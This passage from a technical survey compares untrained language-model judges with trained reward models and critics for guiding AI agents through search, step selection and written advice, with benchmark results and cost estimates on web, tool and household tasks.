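*Beam search* carries several unfinished runs forward at once. Xia and colleagues describe a version that keeps five states and tries five continuations of each:

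1. Sample 25 first actions and carry them out.
2. Score the 25 resulting states.
3. Keep the five states with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Sample five next actions from each of the five states, which gives 25 new states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the remaining runs have ended.

The judge's input now includes the environment's response to each action, which was not available when it compared proposals. But the agent has to carry out all 25 actions, and each set of five has to start from the same state, so the environment must be able to copy a state partway through a task.

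Beam search on a 15-step task takes up to 15 × 25 = 375 policy calls and 375 scores. Best-of-5 on the same task takes 75 policy calls and one choice from a list. Xia and colleagues report beam search only for their trained reward model, which averaged 63.3 over nine tasks with beam search and 61.5 with best-of-5. That 1.8-point gain is small for up to five times as many policy calls, and an untrained judge has to score half-finished runs without having learned from any outcomes.

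### Tree search

Beam search never goes back to a state it has dropped. Tree search keeps earlier states, so the agent can return to one if the current path turns out badly. The judge's score takes the place of the state's value.

Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, was an early version for language-model agents. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. At each round, the search starts at the beginning of the task and moves down the tree, always to the state s with the highest value of

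UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the state's estimated value, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to the state before it, and w sets how much the search explores. Suppose w = 1 and the search has visited a results page ten times, going from there to shoe A eight times and to shoe B twice. If shoe A has a value of 0.8 and shoe B has a value of 0.6, the formula gives 1.34 for shoe A and 1.67 for shoe B, so the search tries shoe B next even though its value is lower.

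When the search reaches a state that it hasn't explored, the policy samples five actions, the agent carries them out, and the judge scores the results. The score combines two parts:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is a rating of the run so far, produced by prompting the same model that serves as the policy. SC(s) is higher when the policy has proposed the same action several times, on the theory that repeated proposals are more often right. The search then follows the most promising states until the run ends and averages the final reward into the value of every state along the way.

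Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 50 requests from the web shop:

| Method | Average score | Requests fully met |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 53.8 | 28% |
| Best of 30 runs | 59.1 | 32% |
| 30 runs, with written reflections on earlier failures | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS, 30 runs | 75.9 | 38% |

This is weaker evidence for untrained judges than it looks, because the search also used the shop's true reward. Whenever a run ended in a purchase, that reward went into the values, and the search stopped if the purchase was right. In effect, the agent could make up to 30 purchases and learn the exact score of each. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the environment also revealed whether each answer was correct. The judge still contributed there, since LATS answered 63 percent of the questions correctly with the model's ratings and only 37 percent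 with the true feedback alone.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used the judge's scores instead of the true reward. Its method was *best-first search*, which keeps a list of unexplored states and always continues from the one with the highest score. The judge, GPT-4o, received the instruction, the screenshots so far, the earlier actions and the current web address, and rated the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). Each state's score was the average of 20 ratings. The search looked up to five actions ahead, tried up to five actions from each state, and examined at most 20 states before the agent committed to the best one.

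On VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and a classifieds site, search raised GPT-4o's success from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, success rose from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. Koh and colleagues then changed the judge while keeping the same agent and search, on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Source of the scores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
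| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one reading | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-34B, 20 readings | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 readings | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 readings | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 readings from the untrained judge produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the true reward did, while a single reading produced only about a fifth. The true reward isn't quite an upper limit here because it gives no credit for partial progress, but the gap shows that better scores would have helped.

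They also had the same judge choose among finished runs, but this levelled off at about 30 percent with seven runs. Tree search reached 32 percent examining only five states per move, which took about as much computation as five full runs. Looking one action ahead was also enough to reach 32 percent, so most of the benefit came from trying the next action and seeing what happened.

Later work has looked for faster alternatives to expanding one state after another. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs many attempts in parallel and, at certain steps, uses a trained model's scores to drop weak attempts and copy strong ones. Others have moved the search into training, where agents already work in environments that researchers can copy. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to decide which of a coding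 agent's practice runs to branch or stop. In one version, the scores come from a prompted 7-billion-parameter judge. The scores affect only which runs are collected, and the policy learns from the true outcomes.

### Written criticism

A judge can also explain what is wrong and leave the agent to act on the explanation. If the judge comments during a run, the agent reads the comment and continues from its current state, so no steps have to be undone. If the judge comments on a finished run, the agent starts again in a fresh environment with the criticism in its prompt.

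LATS includes the second kind. After each failed run, the model reads the history and the final reward, then writes notes on what went wrong and how to do better. Both the policy and the judge read these notes in later rounds. Removing the notes lowered the result on HotPotQA from 63 to 58 percent, a much smaller loss than removing the ratings caused. In the web shop, Zhou and colleagues found that the notes were often too generic to help, and the agent kept making similar mistakes. The notes also relied on the true reward, and a judge without it must first detect that the run has failed.

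More recent systems collect advice from several runs. In *ReGE* (2026), a model inspects earlier attempts at a task and writes guidance for the next agent. The study compares this with giving that agent the complete run that a judge considered most likely to be correct. In both cases, the new agent is prompted to follow the material but verify it along the way. Kang and colleagues combined criticism with selection by choosing among proposed actions during each run and having the policy summarise the first run to guide a second. This beat best-of-7 with less than half the estimated token use.

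### What a 15-step task costs

The table shows what each method needs for a 15-step task, with the settings above and one policy call per proposed action. "Up to" marks the searches that can stop early.

| Method | Policy calls | Judge calls | Actions carried out | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 15 | 0 | 15 | Nothing special |
| Best-of-5, judged from a list | 75 | 1 | 75 | Five fresh copies |
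| Five proposals per step, judged from a list | 75 | 15 | 15 | Nothing special |
| Beam search, 5 states × 5 continuations | up to 375 | up to 375 | up to 375 | Copying any state |
| Best-first search, 20 states per move | up to 1,500 | up to 300 | up to 1,500 | Returning to any state |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 30 runs × 5 continuations | up to 2,250 | up to 2,250 | up to 2,250 | Returning to any state |

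For best-first search, the table counts each score as one call. Koh and colleagues' 20 readings per score would turn 300 calls into 6,000.

Calls to the judge also differ in length. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a judge of five finished runs reads 75,000 tokens. A judge that chooses among proposals rereads the growing history at each step, for a total of 105,000 tokens plus the proposals. In beam search, the judge reads 25 histories at every step, for a total of 3 million tokens. Reusing the computation for repeated text can reduce the work, but beam search still needs far more computation than the other two methods.

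### When the agent can't go back

Search requires the agent to be able to return to the state before an action, which is impossible after it sends an email or makes a purchase. Beam search and tree search are therefore unsafe unless something keeps the agent from trying such actions. Best-of-N has the same problem, since finishing a shopping task five times means making five purchases. Choosing among proposed actions before executing one avoids the problem for the actions that the judge rejects, but the agent still sends the wrong email if the judge approves it.

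Returning to an earlier state can be difficult even when every action is harmless. Koh and colleagues found that the browser's back button could lose the scroll position and any text already typed into a form, so they reset the whole website and replayed the actions that led to the state they wanted. Replaying is slow because rebuilding a state at step 10 means repeating nine earlier steps. In the beam search above, it could raise the number of actions from 375 to 3,000.

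Rerunning an agent's commands to return to an earlier state can also fail. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, point out that the same commands can give different results when they depend on the time, outside systems or the order in which processes run. They also considered the tools for saving a running software container too unreliable, which left their coding agent with two methods, choosing among proposed actions and choosing among finished runs. With a trained scorer, each method raised success on 50 software issues from about 23 to 32 percent, and the two together reached 40 percent.

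Engineers have since made it much easier to save a state. The system in *SPROUT* (2026) saves a coding agent's files after every turn and forbids background processes, so it only has to restore the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to an earlier state within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to the remote services that an agent has changed. These tools weaken the case against tree search for work inside a sandbox. But *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) warns that a restored environment may behave differently when outside services are involved. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo an agent's effects on people, such as an email someone has already read.

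The web agent in *WebOperator* (2025) looks for signs that an action is irreversible, such as a click on a button that isn't just for navigation or a network request that changes data on the server. After an irreversible action, the agent discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current one. This keeps it from trying to return to a state that no longer exists, but it can't undo the action itself, such as a bad purchase.

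### Predicting an action's effect

Another solution is to have a language model describe what an action would do, and to judge the description. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer that works this way:

1. The policy proposes several actions, and a second prompt removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change.
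3. A judge scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several predictions and scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and repeats the process on the real page that follows.

For the sneaker, the model might predict that clicking "Buy now" would place an order without a colour selected. The judge can then reject the click before the agent places the order. With five proposals per step and one prediction for each, a 15-step task takes 75 predictions and 75 scores on top of the policy's calls, but the agent carries out only 15 actions.

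Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 tasks from VisualWebArena and on two sets of about 100 tasks each on real websites. GPT-4o was the judge, and they varied the model that wrote the predictions:

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
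| WebDreamer, predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by a trained 7B model | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Prediction gave most of the benefit of tree search on VisualWebArena in much less time. A task took about 3 to 4 minutes with WebDreamer, 12 to 16 minutes with tree search and a little over a minute with the policy alone. WebDreamer also worked on real websites, where Gu and colleagues could not run tree search because nobody can reset the sites. The small untrained model's predictions helped on only one of the three benchmarks, but training it on 3.1 million examples of web pages before and after an action brought its performance close to GPT-4o's.

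The predictions mattered, since success rose only slightly above that of the policy alone when the judge scored the proposed actions directly, without predictions. Predicting two or three steps ahead gave worse results than predicting one, because the model generated convenient next actions that were not available on the predicted page. This made all the options look about equally good.

Judging an action before it happens always involves some prediction, even when no separate model generates that prediction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol and examined its mistakes. Two-thirds of its clear errors were about what a command would do or whether it could run.

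The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several ways that systems after WebDreamer use predictions. Some use them to rank candidates. For example, one software system writes imaginary test reports for proposed repairs before running the slower, real tests. Others have the policy rewrite its proposals when none looks good enough. The simplest systems check a single action and let the agent proceed only if they predict success. Many of the newer systems fine-tune the prediction model, so they are not training-free.

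## Can an untrained judge match a trained reward model?

Most of the gains described so far are measured against the same agent without a judge. Finding out whether a judge can replace a trained reward model requires testing both on the same candidates. In the few agent studies that have done this, the trained model usually won, sometimes against a much larger judge. In some cases, such as the robot videos above, the untrained judge won; there, with repeated readings, it beat the best trained reward model by six points. The trained model's lead also often shrank or disappeared on tasks unlike those in its training data.

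### Three scorers on nine tasks

Xia and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison. They used LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the policy and tested three ways of scoring its runs.

The *value-trained* scorer is the one described in the first section, which learns to predict the values of states from a tree search. The *outcome-trained* scorer doesn't need a search. Xia and colleagues sampled 16 complete runs for each training instruction and trained a copy of the policy so that this quantity matched each run's final reward:

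score of a run = β · log(π_θ(run) / π_ref(run))

Here π_θ(run) is the probability the trained copy assigns to the run's actions, π_ref(run) is the probability a reference model assigns to them, and β is 0.05. A run's probability is the product of its actions' probabilities, so the run's score is the sum of its actions' scores. For example, if the trained copy assigns an action twice the probability that the reference model does, the action scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

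The third scorer is a judge with 8 billion parameters that was not trained to judge runs. Its prompt describes it as an expert in "which trajectory is better and closer to solving the task", then gives the task, the goal and all five candidate runs. The judge must answer by calling a function whose only field is a number from 1 to 5.

Xia and colleagues asked the judge to choose among five runs because scoring each one separately could produce ties. But this requires fitting all five runs into one prompt, and the function has no field for reasoning before the answer.

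They compared the three scorers with the *greedy run*, the single run the policy produces when it always takes its most probable output. Most of the scores below are the average percentage of a task that the agent completed. Asterisks mark the three tasks that supplied the training data.

| Task | Average turns | Test tasks | Greedy run | Judge | Outcome-trained | Value-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
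| Web shop* | 3 | 200 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Maze | 4.3 | 25 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 5 | 60 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Household* | 6 | 134 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Tool operations | 6 | 40 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 43.9 |
| BabyAI (simple household instructions) | 10 | 112 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Science laboratory* | 15 | 90 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 50.1 |
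| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 20 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 20 | 60 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| Overall, weighted by test tasks | | | 52.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

The judge averaged 0.6 points below the greedy run, and Xia and colleagues concluded that a model of this size can't guide an agent effectively without reward learning. But the results varied widely by task. The judge beat the greedy run on five of the nine tasks and had the best score of all on tool queries. Its large losses came from the science laboratory and the planning puzzles. On the other seven tasks together, it scored about 58 and the greedy run about 55. If every task counted equally, the judge would finish 0.3 points ahead overall.

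The value-trained scorer's lead is much better supported. It beat the judge by 9.4 points overall and on eight of the nine tasks, including five of the six that were not in its training data.

Xia and colleagues suggest that judges do better on simpler tasks with smaller search spaces. The number of available actions doesn't explain the results well, since the planning puzzles have only 8 kinds of action and the tool operations have 16. Run length fits the results better. The judge did worse than the greedy run on all three tasks that average 15 turns or more, and better on five of the six shorter ones.

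### Was the judge bad, or were the runs?

Long runs can be hard both to judge and to sample well. To get five different runs, the policy has to sample less probable outputs some of the time, and over 20 turns these can add up to a much worse run. A judge should therefore be compared with *mean-of-N*, the average result of the N sampled runs, which is what random selection would give. The study's result tables don't include it.

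On the planning puzzles, the judge's choices scored 22.9 and the greedy run scored 37.7. If the five sampled runs averaged 20, the judge did about 3 points better than random selection, and the loss relative to the greedy run came from sampling. If they averaged 30, the judge did about 7 points worse than random selection. The published numbers fit both possibilities, but the first is more plausible because the trained scorers also fell below the greedy run on these puzzles. In the science laboratory, the outcome-trained scorer also fell 13 points below the greedy run there.

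A separate test looked at the scorers' accuracy directly. Xia and colleagues took pairs of states in which the agent had made clearly different amounts of progress, with a gap of more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how often each scorer preferred the better state:

| Task | Judge | Value-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool queries | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| PDDL | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Maze | 65.8% | 94.7% |
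| BabyAI | 65.7% | 77.0% |
| Jericho | 46.0% | 64.9% |
| Tool operations | 42.1% | 57.9% |

The untrained judge was less accurate than a coin flip on two tasks, but more accurate than the trained scorer on the planning puzzles. The planning result is odd, because when both chose among whole runs of the same puzzles, the judge's choices scored 10 points lower.

One likely reason is that the input did not all fit in the judge's context window. Xia and colleagues report that text beyond the model's limit was cut off, and more often as they added candidates. LLaMA-3-8B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Fitting five runs of 20 turns into it would leave about 80 tokens per turn for the agent's reasoning, its action and the environment's response. By contrast, the pairwise test needed only two states per prompt, and the trained scorer always processed one run at a time.

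The pairs were also easier to judge than the real choice, which is among five runs by the same policy on the same puzzle. Those runs may all end with similar progress, and a judge that can tell progress of 0.2 from 0.6 may not be able to tell 0.2 from 0.3.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss. If a judge can't read some runs or can't tell them apart, its choice should be close to random, and its result close to mean-of-N. To do worse than that, it must prefer worse runs. So either the judge did prefer worse runs, perhaps because it favored a certain position or a confident tone, or the sampled runs were much worse than the greedy one.

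The picture is clearer in a second experiment, for which Xia and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on expert runs from the three training tasks:

| Task | Greedy run | Judge | Outcome-trained | Value-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 61.4 | 60.5 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Household | 71.6 | 64.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Science laboratory | 66.6 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 76.1 |

The judge fell below the greedy run on all three tasks, and a lack of good runs can't explain this. On the household tasks, the trained scorers found a successful run 94.8 percent of the time, so at least that share of the five-run sets contained one. If the judge chose from similar sets, it rejected an available success in about 30 percent of the tasks. It might still have beaten random selection, but it missed most of the possible gain.

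The trained scorer had an advantage that no prompt can supply, since it was trained on the outcomes of thousands of runs in these environments. When Xia and colleagues removed both the agent's reasoning and the environment's responses, leaving mainly the actions, a scorer trained in the same way still averaged 58.3 on the nine tasks. It seems to have learned which sequences of actions tend to lead to success, which is different from checking whether a run meets the request.

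### Would a stronger judge have done better?

LLaMA-3-8B is a poor judge by other measures as well. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, collected 984 decisions by agents that use software tools. Each test case contains the history, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The cases come from four existing sets of tasks:

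| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, untrained | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to name the right action | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
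| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

LLaMA-3-8B did slightly worse than guessing, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were correct about three-quarters of the time. The nine-task result above therefore can't be extended to stronger judges.

A trained model with only 4 billion parameters nevertheless had the highest average accuracy. It reasoned about the two actions before choosing one, and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 49.4 to 78.6 percent. An untrained model more than three times as large reached only 63.0 percent.

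But the trained model's lead over the strongest judges comes entirely from BFCL, which supplied part of its training data. It beat GPT-5 by 42 points there. Across the other three sets it averaged 76.0 percent, compared with 84.5 for GPT-5 and 84.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those two judges' scores may be somewhat too high, because both models also helped check the benchmark's labels.

One BFCL case suggests why training mattered so much there. An agent had to copy some files into another folder. The wrong action gave the copy command a file's full path, which works on most computers. In this simulated file system, the command works only on files in the current folder, so the agent had to change folders first. A judge that relies on general knowledge can easily approve the wrong action, even with the tool's description in the prompt, whereas a trained scorer can learn this file system's rule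 from examples.

### Judging steps on websites

Researchers have most often compared trained and untrained scorers on web tasks. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) scores single steps because web agents can't undo some actions, such as booking a plane ticket.

Their scorer, also called Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For the sneaker request, the list might include finding waterproof shoes, filtering by price and selecting the colour. For each proposed action, the model writes a short comment and then judges every item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The action's score is

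score = (1/L) · Σ_l [P_l(Yes) + 0.5 · P_l(In Progress)]

where L is the number of items on the checklist and P_l is the model's probability for an answer on item l. If the model is certain that one of four items is done, one is in progress and two are untouched, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375.

To create training data for Web-Shepherd, annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and recorded themselves completing them. This produced 851 tasks with 9,473 correct actions, and language models supplied about 31,000 wrong alternatives. Kim and colleagues then tested Web-Shepherd and GPT-4o on new decisions, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. On 707 decisions from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on many websites, GPT-4o chose the correct action 26 to 34 percent of the time when it rated each action from 1 to 5, and 47 to 52 percent of the time when it used a checklist. The 8-billion-parameter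 version of Web-Shepherd chose correctly 80 to 86 percent of the time using the same checklists.

This test probably overstates how well the trained model judges actions. In both the training data and the test, the correct actions came from human demonstrations and the wrong ones came from language models, some of which were used for both. A trained model could therefore do well on the test by recognising human actions, without learning what makes them correct.

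Guided search is a better test, because all the candidates come from one policy. At every step of 165 tasks from WebArena-lite, the policy proposed five actions and the agent carried out the one with the highest score:

| Scorer | Policy: GPT-4o-mini | Policy: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained, no checklist | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
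| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.6% | 39.4% |

Without a checklist, the untrained judge led a policy running on the same model to complete 13 fewer of the 165 tasks than it did with no judge. With a checklist, the weaker policy completed one more task than it did with no judge, and the stronger policy completed eight fewer. Both policies did better with Web-Shepherd, the trained reward model. However, the only untrained judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that had also been clearly worse than GPT-4o at choosing single steps. The experiment shows that a trained reward model can beat a weak untrained judge, but not how a strong untrained judge would have done.

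Web-Shepherd looks weaker on a later benchmark. In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,150 decisions from four web environments and counted a scorer as right only if it preferred the correct action to all four alternatives. GPT-5 was right in 65.5 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 60.3 percent. The paper's own trained model, also called WebArbiter, reached 74.6 percent with 7 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *webarbiter models*, a version with 3 billion parameters scored 59.1 percent, still better than the larger Web-Shepherd.

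Web-Shepherd had beaten GPT-4o by about 30 points on its creators' benchmark, but it fell behind GPT-4o on the new one. The format may explain part of the reversal, since the untrained models now compared two actions at a time instead of rating each one separately. The new benchmark also includes enterprise software and open-ended research on live websites, which the older benchmark did not cover.

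WebArbiter learned from Web-Shepherd's data, so they differ mainly in training method. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, wrote explanations that first state what a good action should achieve in the current situation and then compare the candidates by that standard. WebArbiter first learned to imitate these explanations, then reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct verdicts. The project's data page, *WebArbiter* (2026), lists 9,642 examples for the first stage and 18,921 pairs for the second. In guided search on WebArena-lite, WebArbiter beat Web-Shepherd by up to 6.4 points.

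Such elaborate explanations may not be necessary. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a scorer trained on the same data to learn only which choices were correct, though it also received predictions of how each action would change the page. This scorer also beat the untrained judges reported for this benchmark, and its accuracy was close to WebArbiter's.

Training can also help a model judge finished web runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that the untrained model o4-mini was a strict judge. On WebArena, 81 percent of the runs it accepted were successful, but it accepted only 58 percent of the successful runs. A trained judge with 7 billion parameters also accepted few failed runs, but it missed fewer successful ones and needed only two calls per run. Strictness matters less for choosing among several runs than for grading, because the agent needs only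 one good run from each set.

### Training a critic to give advice

Training can also improve a judge that writes advice instead of scores. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, developed a method called CADDIE that works as follows:

1. An agent with fixed weights works on a task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. A critic reads the history and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice.
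3. The agent continues from the same state once with each piece of advice.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the critic more likely to write the advice that led to success.

Nobody has to label steps or write reference answers for the critic. The agent chooses when to call the critic for advice, up to three times per run.

Polezhaev and colleagues compared their trained critic, a Qwen3-4B model, with the same model before training and with Kimi K3, a much more capable model that was also not trained as a critic. They used the simulated household and questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from two to four passages. For the questions, the agent searched either 20 supplied passages or all of Wikipedia.

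| Agent and task | No critic | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Kimi K3, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied passages | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikipedia | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, household | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, supplied passages | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3, supplied passages | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

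For the small agent with supplied passages, replacing the untrained critic with Kimi K3 added 6 points, while training the critic added almost 24. With Wikipedia, the trained critic led Kimi K3 by only 2 points, within the margin of error.

Both untrained critics made the stronger agents worse, and Kimi K3 scored 8 points lower when it acted as its own critic. The trained critic helped these agents, even though it was trained only on the small agent's runs. Lack of skill at the task evidently doesn't explain the harm from the untrained critics, since Kimi K3 answered far more questions than the small critic could by itself.

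Part of the trained critic's advantage may come from learning how the benchmark marks answers. MuSiQue counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. A critic trained on these marks can steer the agent towards short answers in the expected form. This can't explain the result on the household tasks, where the environment checks whether the agent has done the task.

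These results also don't show that advice is better than scores. Polezhaev and colleagues note that comparing the two would need matched procedures and equal computation, conditions they didn't test.

### When training fails to transfer

An agent used for many kinds of tasks needs a scorer that works outside its training data. Polezhaev and colleagues paired their two question-answering critics with a larger agent, Qwen3.8-27B, on three new kinds of task: long web searches (DeepDive), customer service for a shop, and customer service for an airline.

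| Critic | DeepDive | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 46.1% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 41.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Agent-RRM, trained on other tasks | 48.4% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| CADDIE, trained with supplied passages | 44.5% | 59.1% | 75.6% |
| CADDIE, trained with Wikipedia | 49.8% | 58.1% | 78.1% |

The critic trained with Wikipedia was the only one that helped on all three benchmarks, though its gain on DeepDive was too small to be meaningful. The critic trained with supplied passages made the agent worse at web search, perhaps because its training included no cases where the evidence could be missing. Kimi K3 was the best critic for the shop but among the worst for the airline. Small differences in the shop and airline columns are uncertain because there were only 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks.

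The worst result came from Agent-RRM, which cut the agent's success on the airline tasks by 25 points. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) introduced this trained reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, for mathematics, question answering and web research. It was designed to criticise completed attempts so that an agent could revise them. Here it had to give advice during a run, in a field it was not designed for.

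Some trained scorers also did poorly on the tool benchmark. Web-Shepherd scored 49.2 percent, no better than guessing, and three scorers trained on mathematics reached between 50.8 and 52.8 percent. Training can even make a model worse. Qwen3-4B was right in 63.5 percent of the GTA cases without training, but in only 38.1 percent after learning to name the right action on BFCL and ToolSandbox. A version trained with reinforcement learning instead was right in 84.7 percent. Li and colleagues think that the first trained version learned patterns specific to its training tasks.

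Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave unstable results across web environments when the model had not first learned to write good explanations. The value-trained scorer of Xia and colleagues transferred well without reinforcement learning. Although all its training data came from three environments and one policy, it raised the average score of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9. It also raised the average of Qwen2.5-14B by 7 points, but lowered that policy's score on tool queries from 80.0 to 48.3. A good average can therefore hide a large drop on one task, and finding such a drop requires testing each combination of policy and task.

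An untrained judge can also fail on a new task, as Kimi K3 did on the airline task. But a better prompt or a newer model may fix the problem within a day, while a trained scorer may need new data.

### What training costs, and when it pays

A trained scorer does not always need much data. With about 4,000 training states, Xia and colleagues' value-trained scorer averaged 57.6 on the nine tasks, more than five points above the judge. Training on the full set of roughly 48,000 states raised the average to 61.5, about one point for each doubling of the data. The scorer that did so well on BFCL apparently learned from fewer than 700 examples.

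Collecting the training data is usually harder than training the model on it. Web-Shepherd's training took about 16 GPU-hours, which would cost less than 20 dollars at the price Kim and colleagues give for renting a more powerful chip. The human work cost more. Annotators took a three-hour course, wrote and carried out the tasks, and wrote programs to check the results. Project managers then discarded 15 percent of the data.

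Where programs can check the outcome, a large amount of computation replaces most of this work. The tree searches behind the value-trained scorer could run up to 200 playouts for each of about 12,000 instructions, or 2.4 million in total. The outcome-trained scorer needed about 190,000 complete runs. Training one CADDIE critic for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128 implies roughly 250,000 continued runs or more.

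CADDIE and the tree search also need an environment that can return to an earlier state, but only during training, so this requirement is less restrictive than it is for search at inference time. A critic or step scorer can learn in a simulated shop and then guide an agent in a real one if the two are similar enough.

Once trained, a small scorer costs little to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd cost about a tenth as much per decision as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. They also estimate that a tree search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. Prices have changed since 2025, but judging each step still takes many calls.

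Training a reward model therefore makes most sense for an agent that makes many decisions in one environment, especially if that environment has its own rules and can report success automatically. An example is a company whose agent uses the same internal software all day. For a few tasks in many different settings, a strong untrained judge is more practical, and it may also be more accurate on unfamiliar tools. The judge's size matters in that case, since Qwen3's accuracy on the tool benchmark rose from 43.9 percent with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0 percent with 14 billion.

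Anyone who can collect enough data to train a scorer may also be able to train the policy itself. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained their small agent directly on MuSiQue with supplied passages, its success rate rose from 21.6 to 49.7 percent, slightly higher than the original agent had reached with a trained critic. Adding a new critic for the trained agent raised the rate to 63.6 percent. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning the policy made it worse on tasks outside the training data, while a reward model trained on the same amount of data helped more. If the policy is a commercial model whose weights only the company can change, outsiders can train a scorer but not the policy.

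## Can a score be read from the model's probabilities without asking for a verdict?

A language model assigns a probability to every token of any text it processes, including the record of an agent's run, and those probabilities can serve as the score. Unlike a prompted judge, which has to output a verdict even if it is only a single score token, a model used this way needs no judging prompt and generates no text.

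Likelihood scoring measures only how likely the model would have been to write the same text itself. The expected scores described earlier require asking the model a question about the work. So does the method in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which asks whether an agent completed its task and uses the probability of the token "TRUE". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to a verdict than likelihood scoring does. It puts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads the model's probabilities for these signs, but it then trains a scorer on the result, so its method is not training-free.

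### A large model steering a small one

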